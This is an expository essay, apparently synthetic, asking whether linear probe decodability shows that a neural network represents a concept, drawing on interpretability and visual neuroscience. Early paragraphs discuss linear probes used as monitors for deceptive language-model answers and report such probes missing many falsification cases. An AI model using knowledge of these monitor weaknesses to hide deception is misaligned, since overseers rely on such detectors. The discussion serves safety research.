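# Is linear decodability the right criterion for saying a network represents a concept?

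## Activations, probes and what "represents" can mean

Linear decodability is a criterion researchers use to decide whether a neural network represents a concept. A concept, which many papers call a feature, is any property of the input or the model's situation that someone wants to read from the network's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is in French, whether a statement is false, or whether the model is misleading its user. It is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, compared with a threshold, predicts it to some stated accuracy on inputs not used for fitting. Researchers often directly infer from such a prediction that the network "represents" the concept. Whether that inference is sound depends on which of several possible meanings of "represents" they use.

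A neural network works in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, usually written h. In a large language model, h has thousands of entries, and each layer computes a new h for every token (a word or piece of a word). A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric.

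A probe is a small model that someone trains to predict a concept from activations while the network itself stays frozen. The linear probe computes

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and predicts "yes" when the score is above zero. Fitting it means choosing the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples. The points where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), so a linear probe can be fully right only if some flat boundary has all the "yes" activations on one side and all the "no" activations on the other.

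A safety team would want a probe for deception because a good deceptive answer reads just like an honest one. If the model's activations differ between the two, a probe can flag the deceptive answer by computing one weighted sum per token from activations the model already produces. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one such probe in 2025 from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the probe's weights are the difference between the model's activations at the answers "Yes" and "No".

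The usual metric for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use needs a single threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases there. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, linear probes for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 yet caught only 56.8% of cases at a threshold set for 2% false alarms.

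### The linear representation hypothesis

Probing with a weighted sum makes most sense if networks tend to store concepts in a form that weighted sums can recover. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized it with the wording "Features are represented by direction." Each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ in activation space, and an input whose features are active with strengths x₁, x₂, … produces the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The features can be very complicated functions of the input, because only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

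Elhage and colleagues expect this mainly because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step. A feature stored some other way would take more than one layer to retrieve. They grant that networks can be built to store features nonlinearly, but their intuition is that this is generally inefficient. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which will be important below.

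The slogan doesn't specify how many features it covers. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak reading, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong reading, that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, judged the weak reading well supported and the strong one much more speculative, since a long list of linear features is little evidence about the features missing from the list. He later thought he had been too cautious about the strong view, at least when it is combined with the assumption that each direction has one meaning a human can grasp. He also narrowed the weak claim, saying he had meant that one can often find fairly uncontroversial examples.

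That modest claim is hard to refute. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that a defender of the weak reading can dismiss any counterexample, because that reading only says that some features are represented linearly. They count two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. They recommend limiting every claim to a named model, layer, feature and dataset. They also ask authors to say whether the claim concerns how the representation forms (from input to activation) or how the network uses it (from activation to output).

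Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found a different ambiguity, in the word "linear" itself. They distinguish three readings:

- **Subspace.** Changing the concept always moves the vector along the same line. The step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen".
- **Measurement.** A linear probe gives the probability of the concept, for example that the output will be in French.
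- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone, so that an English continuation becomes a French one with the same meaning.

Park and colleagues prove that these readings agree under certain conditions. At the final layer, a language model gives the next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the activation for the text so far and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. When we take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king", the normalising constant cancels, leaving λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). The difference vector from the subspace reading is therefore also the weight vector of a linear probe. A suitable inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) then converts that vector into the one used for an intervention.

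The proof applies only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but most probing happens at intermediate layers. It also doesn't cover ordinary probes, whose weights are learned from labelled data. Park and colleagues warn that if French text in the training set is mostly about men, the probe for French may partly measure maleness.

Reading a concept from activations and writing one into them also require different kinds of object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by changing the coordinates. If we make the first entry of every activation ten times larger and adjust the next layer to compensate, the network computes exactly what it did before. But a vector that moves activations from English to French now needs a first entry ten times larger, while a probe for French needs a first weight ten times smaller. Both are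 lists of d numbers, so a programmer can easily use one in place of the other, but a list that works for one job doesn't necessarily work for the other.

### Two bits and their difference

A small example shows the difference between these ideas. Suppose a layer has two entries, a and b, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The concept is "a and b differ", which is called exclusive or (XOR).

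| a | b | Do they differ? | a + b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | +2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −2 | +1 |

The two numbers in the activation fully determine the answer, but no linear probe gets all four points right. The probe's score is w₁a + w₂b + c, where c is the offset because b now names a bit. When the scores of the two "yes" points are added, the weights cancel and leave 2c, and the same happens for the two "no" points. A perfect probe would need the first total to be positive and the second to be zero or less, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

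A linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly, for example by predicting "differ" whenever a + b is below 1, which is wrong only at (−1, −1). That 75% accuracy would look moderately good in a results table, but the probe's AUROC is 0.5. Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 on this task, because flipping the signs of both bits keeps the label the same and reverses the order of the scores. For each pair in which a "differ" point scores higher than a "same" point, there is therefore another pair in which a "differ" point scores lower than a "same" point. The 75% depends on one favorable threshold. If the probe instead predicts "differ" only when a + b is below −1, the only point it flags is (−1, −1), where the bits are the same.

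The sum a + b determines the answer, since it is zero exactly when the bits differ. A probe with two thresholds, one on each side of zero, would make no mistakes. The linear probe fails because it has only one weighted sum and one threshold.

Now let the layer have a third entry, the product ab. It is −1 when the bits differ and +1 when they match, so the probe with score −ab is right every time and has an AUROC of 1. The third entry can be computed from the other two, so it adds no information and only changes how the information is arranged.

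Under the measurement reading, the two-entry layer fails and the three-entry layer passes. The subspace reading is harder to satisfy. Flipping b while holding a fixed can turn a matching pair into a differing one. In the three-entry layer, this moves the activation by (0, −2, −2) if a is +1 and by (0, +2, −2) if a is −1. These steps aren't parallel, so the change has no single direction, even though a perfect linear probe exists. An intervention that adds (0, 0, −2) to a matching point changes the third entry to −1 but leaves the bits as they were, which gives an activation that no input produces. The network's output would then depend on which entries the later layers read.

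Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed the activations of OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello, for the state of the board. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes for "black or white" were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The two labels are related by an XOR, since a disc is black if it is "mine" when black is to move or "yours" when white is to move. A researcher who had probed only for colour might have concluded that the model stored the board nonlinearly, or hardly stored it at all.

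### Four relations that the word can name

Neuroscientists face the same confusion about what "represents" means. To address it, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four relations that people appeal to when they claim that a neural response represents something. In its example, a person looks at apples. The feature of interest, s, is whether an apple is ripe; r is the neural response; and n is some other feature, such as colour. The definitions apply unchanged to artificial networks, with the activation as r.

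Three of the four rest on ideas from information theory. The entropy H(s) measures uncertainty about s: H(s) = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible values of s, and in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the uncertainty about s that remains, on average, for someone who has r. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

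The mutual information I(s;r) is zero when s and r are statistically independent and positive under any kind of dependence, including dependence without correlation. In the two-bit example, H(s) is 1 bit because differing and matching are equally likely. The pair (a, b) determines s, so I(s;r) is also 1 bit. Neither a nor b alone changes the odds, so testing the entries one at a time would not detect the concept.

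**Sensitivity** is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the response removes. (In testing, the same word means the fraction of positive cases that a test catches.) It is 1, the maximum, for both the two-entry and the three-entry layer. Sensitivity does not depend on how the information is arranged, so it is a very generous notion of representation. No layer can carry more information about the input than the input itself, so the raw text given to a language model scores at least as high as any later layer on any property of the text.

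**Specificity** is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's entropy that the concept accounts for. Four equally likely activations have an entropy of 2 bits, and the concept accounts for 1 bit, so both layers have a specificity of one half. A layer that kept only the product ab would have a specificity of 1. A language model's activations vary with everything in the text, so the specificity of a whole layer to any one concept will be tiny. Someone who claims high specificity usually means that of a single neuron or direction, and should say so.

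**Invariance** to another feature n is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s). It measures how little n affects the response once the value of the concept is fixed. Take n to be the bit a. Among the inputs where the bits differ, 1 bit of variation remains in the activation, and a accounts for all of it, so the invariance is 0 for both layers. In practice, this can make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a is always +1 in the training data. Then the bits differ exactly when b is −1, and a linear probe on the two-entry layer will classify that data perfectly, but it will be wrong on every input where a is −1.

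| Activation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to a | Best linear accuracy | Best linear AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 75% | 0.5 |
| (a, b, ab) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| ab alone | 1 | 1 | no variation left | 100% | 1 |

**Functionality** is missing from the table because nobody can calculate it from the activations. A response is functional with respect to a concept if later processing gets its information about the concept from that response. Pohl and colleagues insist that this is a causal question, best settled by changing the response and observing the effect downstream. Suppose two networks share the layer (a, b). One computes the product and outputs whether the bits differ, while the other copies a to its output without using b. The first row of the table is the same for both. But flipping b inside the layer changes the first network's output and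 not the second's, because only the first uses the information about whether the bits differ.

A linear probe bears directly on only one of these relations, sensitivity, and only partly. Pohl and colleagues estimate sensitivity from a probe that outputs probabilities. They subtract the probe's average log loss on test data from H(s), then divide by H(s). The log loss is −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right answer. The estimate is exact if the probe's probabilities are correct, but only a lower bound if the probe is too simple for the relationship. On the two-entry layer, the bound is as loose as possible. Opposite points share a label, so any change in the weights that lowers the loss at one point raises it by more at the other, and the best a linear probe can do is output 50% everywhere. Its log loss is then 1 bit, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 0 when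 the true value is 1.

A linear probe's success is easier to interpret than its failure. If a probe beats chance on fresh data, the activations carry some information about the concept in a form that one weighted sum can extract. This doesn't establish specificity, because the weights can ignore most of what varies in the layer. It doesn't establish invariance either, unless the experimenter deliberately varies the other features. It is at most a hint of functionality. Many neuroscientists use linear decoders because a single downstream neuron could read out the same information. They call information in this format explicit, but the fact that a neuron could read it isn't evidence that any neuron does.

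So if "represents" means that a layer contains the information, the two-entry layer represents whether its two bits differ. If it means that a linear probe can decode the information, the layer doesn't represent this. If it means that later computation uses the information, we can't tell from the layer alone. Which of these should "represents" mean?

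## Linear readout as the mark of explicit representation

The best-developed case for linear decodability comes from research on vision, and it starts with an objection to the broadest definition, on which "represents" only means "contains the information". By that definition, the retina represents every object that a person can recognise in a glimpse, because all the visual information the brain receives has passed through it. The visual cortex would then add nothing to the representation. But DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, estimate that about half of a monkey's neocortex processes vision, so the definition leaves out most of what vision involves.

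The neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox argued in *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007) that the visual areas change the format of visual information. The retina holds it in a form that is hard to decode, and later areas rearrange it until a very simple decoder can extract it.

### Tangled manifolds

About a million retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. Writing down how strongly each one fires during a glimpse gives about a million numbers, which define a point in a space with as many dimensions. One glimpse of a man called Joe gives one point. If Joe turns his head, comes closer or steps into the shade, the point moves, and all the points he could produce form a curved surface called his object manifold. Another man, Sam, has his own manifold. Recognising Joe in any pose means telling which manifold the current point lies on.

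The two manifolds rarely touch, except when something hides so much of a face that Joe and Sam would produce the same image, so the ganglion cells' activity nearly always determines who is there. But the manifolds are tangled, like two sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary fully separates them. DiCarlo and Cox illustrated this with 120-by-120-pixel images of two model faces. Even mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting tangled the manifolds.

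The two-bit XOR example is about the smallest possible tangle. The line segment between its two "differ" points crosses the segment between its two "same" points at (0, 0). In the layer with the third entry ab, the "differ" segment lies at height −1 and the "same" segment at height +1, so a flat boundary fits between them.

An extra dimension computed by a nonlinear function has untangled the two sets. Something similar may happen in the brain. The primary visual cortex (V1) has roughly 100 times as many neurons as the retina has ganglion cells, and DiCarlo and Cox suggest that spreading the signals over this larger space makes flat boundaries easier to find.

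The ventral visual stream runs from V1, its first cortical stage, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). On this account, the manifolds are flat enough by IT for a weighted sum and a threshold to distinguish Joe from Sam. DiCarlo and colleagues call this making the information more explicit, by which they mean "available to simple weighted summation decoding schemes". They point out that no stage can create information about the object, so later stages can only reformat it.

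Like the three-entry XOR layer, a population of neurons can make a concept explicit without being invariant to everything else. Most IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in position and size, but when DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 such neurons, the population still untangled the two faces. It flattened and aligned their manifolds, so that one weighted sum could give the identity and another the pose. The textbook picture of IT instead had neurons that responded to Joe whatever his pose, which would have shrunk each manifold to a single point and lost the pose information.

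### Reading objects from inferior temporal cortex

The first strong evidence came from recordings that Hung and colleagues published in 2005. DiCarlo and Cox report that linear classifiers could accurately identify an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons within 300 milliseconds of the image's appearance, even though the objects varied in position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did hardly any better. The same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of the same size.

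The small gain from nonlinear classifiers is more informative. It suggests that the recorded neurons held little category information that a linear classifier would miss, or at least little that the nonlinear ones could learn to extract. The failure on V1 is harder to interpret because each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the image. A sample of 200 may therefore lack the category information, and a failure for that reason would not be evidence of tangling.

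Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, judged decoders by whether they matched the human pattern of difficulty across tasks, as well as by accuracy. If the brain recognises objects by something like a weighted sum of IT activity, that sum should be less accurate on the tasks people find harder. They rendered 64 objects (eight each of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) against random natural backgrounds to make 5,760 images. In the hardest images, an object could be turned by up to 90 degrees around each axis. The 104 human participants saw images for 100 milliseconds each and picked one of eight answers after each image.

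This gave 64 tests, such as "car or not a car" and "this particular face or another face", at up to three levels of variation. For each test the researchers computed d′, a standard measure of how well an observer tells two cases apart:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Here Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so an observer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The researchers then recorded from hundreds of sites in V4 and IT while two monkeys looked at the same images. They trained various readers on the recordings and compared each reader's 64 values of d′ with the human values.

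Readers based on pixels, V4 or simulated V1 predicted the human pattern very poorly. Learned weighted sums of average IT firing rates predicted it as well as the measurements could show. By extrapolation, such a reader would need about 60,000 IT neurons to match human accuracy too. Readers that used the fine timing of spikes, the correlations between neurons or only the patches of IT that specialise in faces did not predict the pattern any better.

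This is good evidence that linear readout of IT is enough to explain which recognition tasks people find easy, but it doesn't prove that the brain uses a linear readout. Majaj and colleagues say their results don't rule out the more elaborate readouts. They also compared monkey neurons with human choices, assuming that the two species find the same things difficult, and predicted average accuracy on each test rather than the answer to each image.

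### How much a linear reader can separate

The test so far has been only whether a flat boundary exists. A theory of manifold capacity also measures how easily such a boundary can separate a population's activity. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, describe the theory as a way of making untangling precise.

The capacity α measures how many objects a linear reader can separate per dimension of activity. The test gives each of P manifolds, one per object, a random plus or minus label and keeps only n randomly chosen dimensions of the activity. It then checks whether a flat boundary can still separate all the plus manifolds from all the minus manifolds. Such a boundary usually exists when n is large but not when n is small, and α is P divided by the smallest n that is enough.

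Three properties of the manifolds largely settle the answer. The dimension D is the number of independent directions in which a typical manifold spreads out. The radius R is the size of this spread compared with the distance of the manifold's centre from the origin. The third property is how strongly the manifolds' positions and directions of spread are correlated. If we leave the correlations aside, a simple approximation is

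α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

Suppose there are 20 manifolds with D = 10 and R = 1. The capacity is 2/10, or 0.2, so a reader needs about 20/0.2 = 100 dimensions. If the radius shrinks to one half, the capacity rises to 0.5 and 40 dimensions are enough. If instead the dimension falls to 5, the reader needs 50. Twice as many manifolds of the same shape need twice as many dimensions. (The approximation fails for very small manifolds, where it would give an unlimited capacity. For single points the true limit is two per dimension, a classic result from 1965.)

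Because the labels are random, capacity measures how well a linear readout can separate arbitrary groupings of the objects. Reading out one particular concept requires only one grouping to be separable, so a low capacity doesn't rule out a good linear probe for that concept.

Many concepts also come in degrees. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, extended the theory from categories to quantities such as an object's size. The reader's weighted sum must now come within a tolerance ε of the right value y for every point on every manifold:

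|w·x − y| ≤ ε

Capacity is again the number of manifolds divided by the smallest number of dimensions that is enough for a linear readout. If each manifold is a single point and the readout must be exact, capacity is 1, because N weights can satisfy N independent equations. As with categories, capacity rises when the manifolds get smaller or have fewer dimensions.

Slatton and colleagues applied this to recordings from monkeys viewing objects on complex backgrounds. They divided the range of each variable into five intervals, so that each manifold held the responses to 15 images with similar values of one variable, such as size, while the other features varied. Capacity rose from the raw pixels to V4, and from V4 to IT, for size, horizontal position and vertical position. This fits the idea that the ventral stream flattens manifolds. If the ventral stream discarded everything except identity,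 an object's position should be harder to read from IT than from V4.

Slatton and colleagues interpret the measure as the number of neurons a downstream reader would need to decode the variable to the chosen accuracy. On this view, explicitness is a matter of degree, so it makes sense to say that IT represents size more explicitly than V4.

### Equal information in a different format

A better test of the idea would compare two areas that hold the same amount of information about a concept and differ only in how they arrange it. Visual search offers such a case. Suppose a monkey is looking through a series of pictures for a squirrel. Its brain has to combine what it is looking at with what it is looking for. If there are only two possible objects, each of these is one bit, and the picture shows the target exactly when the bits match, which is the XOR example with the labels swapped.

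Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, describe earlier experiments from their laboratory that compared IT with the perirhinal cortex, which receives signals from IT. The researchers used a linear decoder to measure how much target-match information a weighted sum of neurons' responses could extract, and a maximum-likelihood decoder to measure the total in any format. The two areas held the same total. The linear decoder could extract most of it from the perirhinal cortex. It could also extract a large part from IT, but a considerable part there required a quadratic decoder, which can use products of neurons' responses.

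This is the clearest evidence for the linear criterion in this literature. If representing a concept means containing information about it, the two areas represent the target match equally well. The linear criterion captures a real difference in format between them, since a linear readout can recover the target match more easily from the area further along the pathway.

But the result depends on the task. In the earlier experiments, the target often reappeared as the same picture on a grey background. Roth and Rust made the search more realistic by showing four objects in five versions each, with different positions, sizes and backgrounds, and using each object in turn as the target. From 204 recorded units in IT, a linear decoder distinguished matches from distractors about 91% of the time. The maximum-likelihood decoder did slightly better on the pooled data, but not reliably in either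 monkey alone. In this version of the task, almost all the target-match information that the researchers could find in IT could be read out linearly.

They don't know why the two studies differ. The new task requires the animal to recognise an object across its different versions, and that information first becomes linearly readable in IT. Repeating pictures may have produced the nonlinear part in the earlier study, or the nonlinear part may be there in both studies and show up only in larger populations. Another area may also make the comparison and send the result back to IT, in which case the match would be explicit in IT but computed elsewhere.

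The linear signal tracked behaviour. Roth and Rust trained their decoder on trials the monkeys got right and tested it on trials they got wrong. Its accuracy fell below chance, so when a monkey mistook a distractor for the target, the activity in IT tended to lie on the wrong side of the decoder's boundary.

Linear readability can increase even while information is lost. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* (Gáspár, Polack and colleagues, 2019) showed that this happens inside single neurons in V1. A neuron's membrane voltage varies continuously, but the neuron fires only when the voltage passes a threshold. All voltages below the threshold produce no firing, so firing always carries less information than voltage.

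A pair of neurons shows why a firing threshold helps. The first prefers vertical stripes in one position. Its response r is +1 for those stripes, −1 when the black and white stripes are swapped, and 0 for horizontal stripes. Its average response to vertical stripes is therefore also 0, and no single cutoff on r separates the two orientations. The second neuron prefers the swapped stripes, so its response is −r. If each neuron fires only when its response is positive, their summed firing is 1 for vertical stripes in either position and 0 for horizontal stripes, so a linear readout can always distinguish the two orientations.

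Gáspár and colleagues simulated 500 neurons of this kind and had a linear decoder sort stripes into ten orientations. Using the neurons' voltages, the decoder was about 87% accurate when the position of the stripes was fixed, but only 10% accurate, which is chance, when the position varied. As the researchers raised the firing threshold, an ideal decoder only got worse, while the linear decoder improved up to a point and then got worse. The best threshold for the linear decoder was about 3 millivolts above the average voltage, and in recordings from awake mice, V1 neurons had thresholds close to the best value. Thresholding in V1 seems to lose some information about orientation but make what remains easier to read with a weighted sum.

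### From one neuron to a definition

These experiments show that linear readability is a real property of neural activity, distinct from information, and that it tends to increase along the visual pathway. To get from there to a definition of "represents" takes an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. To a good approximation, a neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights and fires if the sum passes a threshold.
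2. So if a linear reader can decode a concept from a population, a single further neuron could signal that concept.
3. If only a nonlinear reader can decode it, no single neuron of this kind could, and the brain has more processing to do before it can act on the concept.
4. To represent a concept is to have it in a form that the rest of the system can act on directly.
5. A population therefore represents a concept if and only if a linear reader can decode it.

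Given the simple model of a neuron, steps 2 and 3 follow mathematically. The model is an idealisation, and the 60,000 neurons in Majaj and colleagues' estimate would be a lot of inputs for one cell, but an approximate version of the argument would still hold.

The argument depends mostly on the definition in step 4, which is partly a choice about words. DiCarlo and Cox write that we can describe recognition as one very complicated function applied to the retina's activity, or as a series of new representations followed by a simple function, and they regard the difference as largely terminological from a computational standpoint. They prefer the second description because it matches the anatomy of the ventral stream and because one neuron can carry out the simple function. The case for a *linear* reader therefore rests on what the next step in the brain can compute. If that step could compute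 something richer than a weighted sum and a threshold, "directly" would cover more formats.

Step 2 also concerns only what a neuron could signal, and critics of the "decoder's dictum" have emphasised that this can differ from what any neuron does signal. For object identity in IT, other evidence helps to connect the two. For example, IT lesions can make animals worse at telling complex objects apart.

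DiCarlo and Cox also address the objection that a linear reader for Joe would classify patterns of activity that are nothing like Joe's as "Joe", because a flat boundary accepts everything on one side of it. They reply that most of these patterns never occur, because neurons have minimum and maximum firing rates and share many of their inputs. This is reasonable for activity caused by ordinary images. It is less convincing for activations edited by hand, since an edit can easily produce a pattern that no input would.

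### The same argument for artificial networks

The first step of the argument is better supported for artificial networks than for the brain, because artificial neurons are programmed to compute a weighted sum and the sum is therefore not an idealisation. Elhage and colleagues give this weighted sum as their main reason for expecting linear features. A whole further layer can read much more than one neuron can, but if a concept is already linear, the layer can use the rest of its capacity for other computations.

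A language model's output depends on its final activation only through weighted sums. Each word's score, or logit, is one such sum, which is why Park and colleagues could show that a contrast between two words is linear there. According to Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual training loss, combined with the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, promotes linear structure in the activations that the model uses for prediction.

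Neither result extends to the middle layers, because more nonlinear layers lie between them and the logits. If these theorems were the reason probes work, we would expect linear structure to be clearest at the end of the network.

Experiments tend to find the opposite. Lee and colleagues survey studies of sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and several other concepts, and in most of them linear probes and linear interventions work best in the middle layers. One broad study, which included hallucination, persuasion and sycophancy, found the best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. For the place or date that a text refers to, performance levels off about halfway through the layers. Researchers have found clearly nonlinear arrangements most often in the last layer.

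This mismatch isn't a contradiction. The theorems cover concepts that appear as contrasts between possible next words, and there may be little need for a model to represent the mood of a whole paragraph linearly once it has computed the next word. But Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem, and until it is resolved, the case for using a linear probe in a middle layer has to rest on experiments rather than a theorem.

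Good performance does not guarantee a linear format either. As Lee and colleagues recount, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a single linear map could take a model's activation for a country to its activation for the capital. But no linear map did well for companies and their chief executives, even though the model had learned those facts too. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps tend to work for pairs of names that often appear together in the training text.

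Evidence from manifold capacity supports the same conclusion. Chou and colleagues trained an image classifier under settings that ranged from "lazy", where the network's internal weights hardly change, to "rich", where it learns features suited to the task. Accuracy on new images improved in both cases, but capacity grew more when training was richer. So training can untangle the manifolds of different classes, as the ventral stream does, but a network can get better at its task with much less untangling.

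### Do brains read linearly?

The argument from a single neuron suggests that the brain mostly uses information that is already linearly decodable. V1 offers a way to test this, because some tasks depend on information that V1 encodes mostly nonlinearly.

In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings from two monkeys that performed such a task. On each trial a monkey saw a striped pattern and had to judge whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide range around the same average. A pattern tilted far in either direction suggests the wide range, while one near the average suggests the narrow range. The best strategy is to square the deviation from the average and compare the result with a threshold. Orientation is linearly decodable from V1, so doing this task well from V1 activity requires squares and products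 of neurons' responses.

The researchers couldn't observe the reader, only V1 and the monkey's choices. But if the brain uses its information efficiently, the patterns of activity that say most about the right answer should also be the ones most closely related to the monkey's choice. In the simplest case, the theory predicts that

correlation of R with the choice = d′ of R / d′ of the animal

Here R can be any function of the recorded activity, such as the product of two neurons' responses, and the correlation is over trials with the same right answer. If a product tells the two categories apart one tenth as well as the monkey does, its correlation with the choice should be 0.1. A brain that read V1 only linearly would show almost no such correlation for products. (For the monkeys' task, Yang and colleagues used a slightly adjusted version of the formula.)

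V1 contained some linear information about the category, but the squares and products contained more. The squares and products were also related to the monkeys' choices, in nearly the proportions the theory predicts. The slope of this relationship estimates how efficiently the brain decodes the information, with 1 as the ideal. It was 0.96 for one monkey and 0.75 for the other.

The researchers shuffled the data to find out where the nonlinear signal came from. They combined the responses of different neurons from different trials with the same orientation, which removes the random noise that neurons share. The relationship remained, but it nearly vanished for squares and products when they combined trials with different orientations. In one monkey, the correlation between predicted and measured values for products fell from 0.53 to 0.04. The information was therefore in how the neurons'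 responses varied together as the orientation changed, and the monkeys' choices reflected it.

These are still correlations, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback to V1 from later areas could produce a similar pattern. They also analysed only the highest-contrast trials. But if their interpretation is right, the brain makes good use of information that a linear probe on V1 would largely miss.

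A defender of the linear criterion could reply that some later population presumably computes the squares and products, and that a final neuron could then take a weighted sum of them. On this view, V1 contains information about the category, but the later population represents it. Yang and colleagues' own model has this form, with the monkey's estimate as a weighted sum of nonlinear functions of V1 activity. But they assumed the linear last step and did not record from the population that would carry it out. Almost any computation fits this form if the nonlinear functions are rich enough. The reply saves the criterion by moving the representation to wherever the readout becomes linear, but the criterion remains a poor guide to which information in V1 the monkey can use.

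## When a linear probe succeeds and proves little

A linear probe on V1 would miss much of the information behind the monkeys' choices. Probes can also succeed when the network has done little or nothing to represent the concept. A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that have no pattern, and even on new data it can often read a concept from a network with random weights. To treat linear decodability as sufficient for representation, we need a way to exclude these cases.

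### Fitting labels by chance

Suppose we label each of p activations "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. How often can a linear probe get all p labels right? Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the answer. Let n be the number of weights in the probe, counting the offset as one, so that n = d + 1 for activations with d entries. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line. The number of labellings that some linear probe fits perfectly is then

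N(p, n) = 2 × [B(p−1, 0) + B(p−1, 1) + … + B(p−1, n−1)]

where B(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out the proof, which adds the points one at a time. Suppose a probe can fit some labelling of p points, and a new point is added. If some fitting boundary passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so both labels are possible. If none does, the point lies on the same side of every fitting boundary, so only one label is possible. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one free weight, so N(p, n−1) of the labellings allow both labels. Therefore N(p+1, n) = N(p, n) + N(p, n−1), which leads to the formula.

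There are 2^p labellings of p points, so the share that a linear probe with n weights can fit equals the chance of getting at most n − 1 heads in p − 1 coin tosses. The two-bit example has four points and three weights. The chance of at most two heads in three tosses is 7/8, so a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings, all except XOR and its reverse.

If the number of points, p, is no larger than the number of probe weights including the bias, n, a linear probe can fit every binary labelling. More generally, the share of labellings it can fit equals the chance of getting at most n − 1 heads in p − 1 fair coin tosses, which is exactly half when p is 2n. This is the limit of two points per dimension from the theory of manifold capacity. For a language model whose activations have 4,096 entries, n is 4,097, so a probe can perfectly fit random labels on 8,194 points half the time. That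 share falls from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that real activations are often not in general position because of their structure, and that a probe can then fit fewer labellings. Even so, a perfect fit to a few thousand training examples is very weak evidence about the network.

Held-out data solves this problem, since a probe that has memorised coin tosses will be right only half the time on new ones. Whether a good held-out score establishes anything more depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, discuss a decoder that tells cats from dogs. If we train it on responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog, then test it on new recordings of responses to the same pictures, it should work even on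 the retina, where cats and dogs in general are not linearly separable. Using more pictures doesn't help if the test repeats them, because the decoder has enough weights to fit each one.

The decoder therefore has to be tested on pictures of new cats and dogs. Even if it succeeds, it might be relying on the shape of the ears or the shape of the eyes. To find out which, Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest testing it on artificial pictures that have only some of the distinguishing features. It is also hard to tell which features safety probes rely on, and some of them do much worse on new kinds of data.

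### Control tasks

In text, the same words appear in both the training and test data. A probe for parts of speech could therefore do well on held-out text by memorising that "dog" is usually a noun and "quickly" an adverb, as long as it can identify the words from the activations. It would not need to find a representation of part of speech in those activations.

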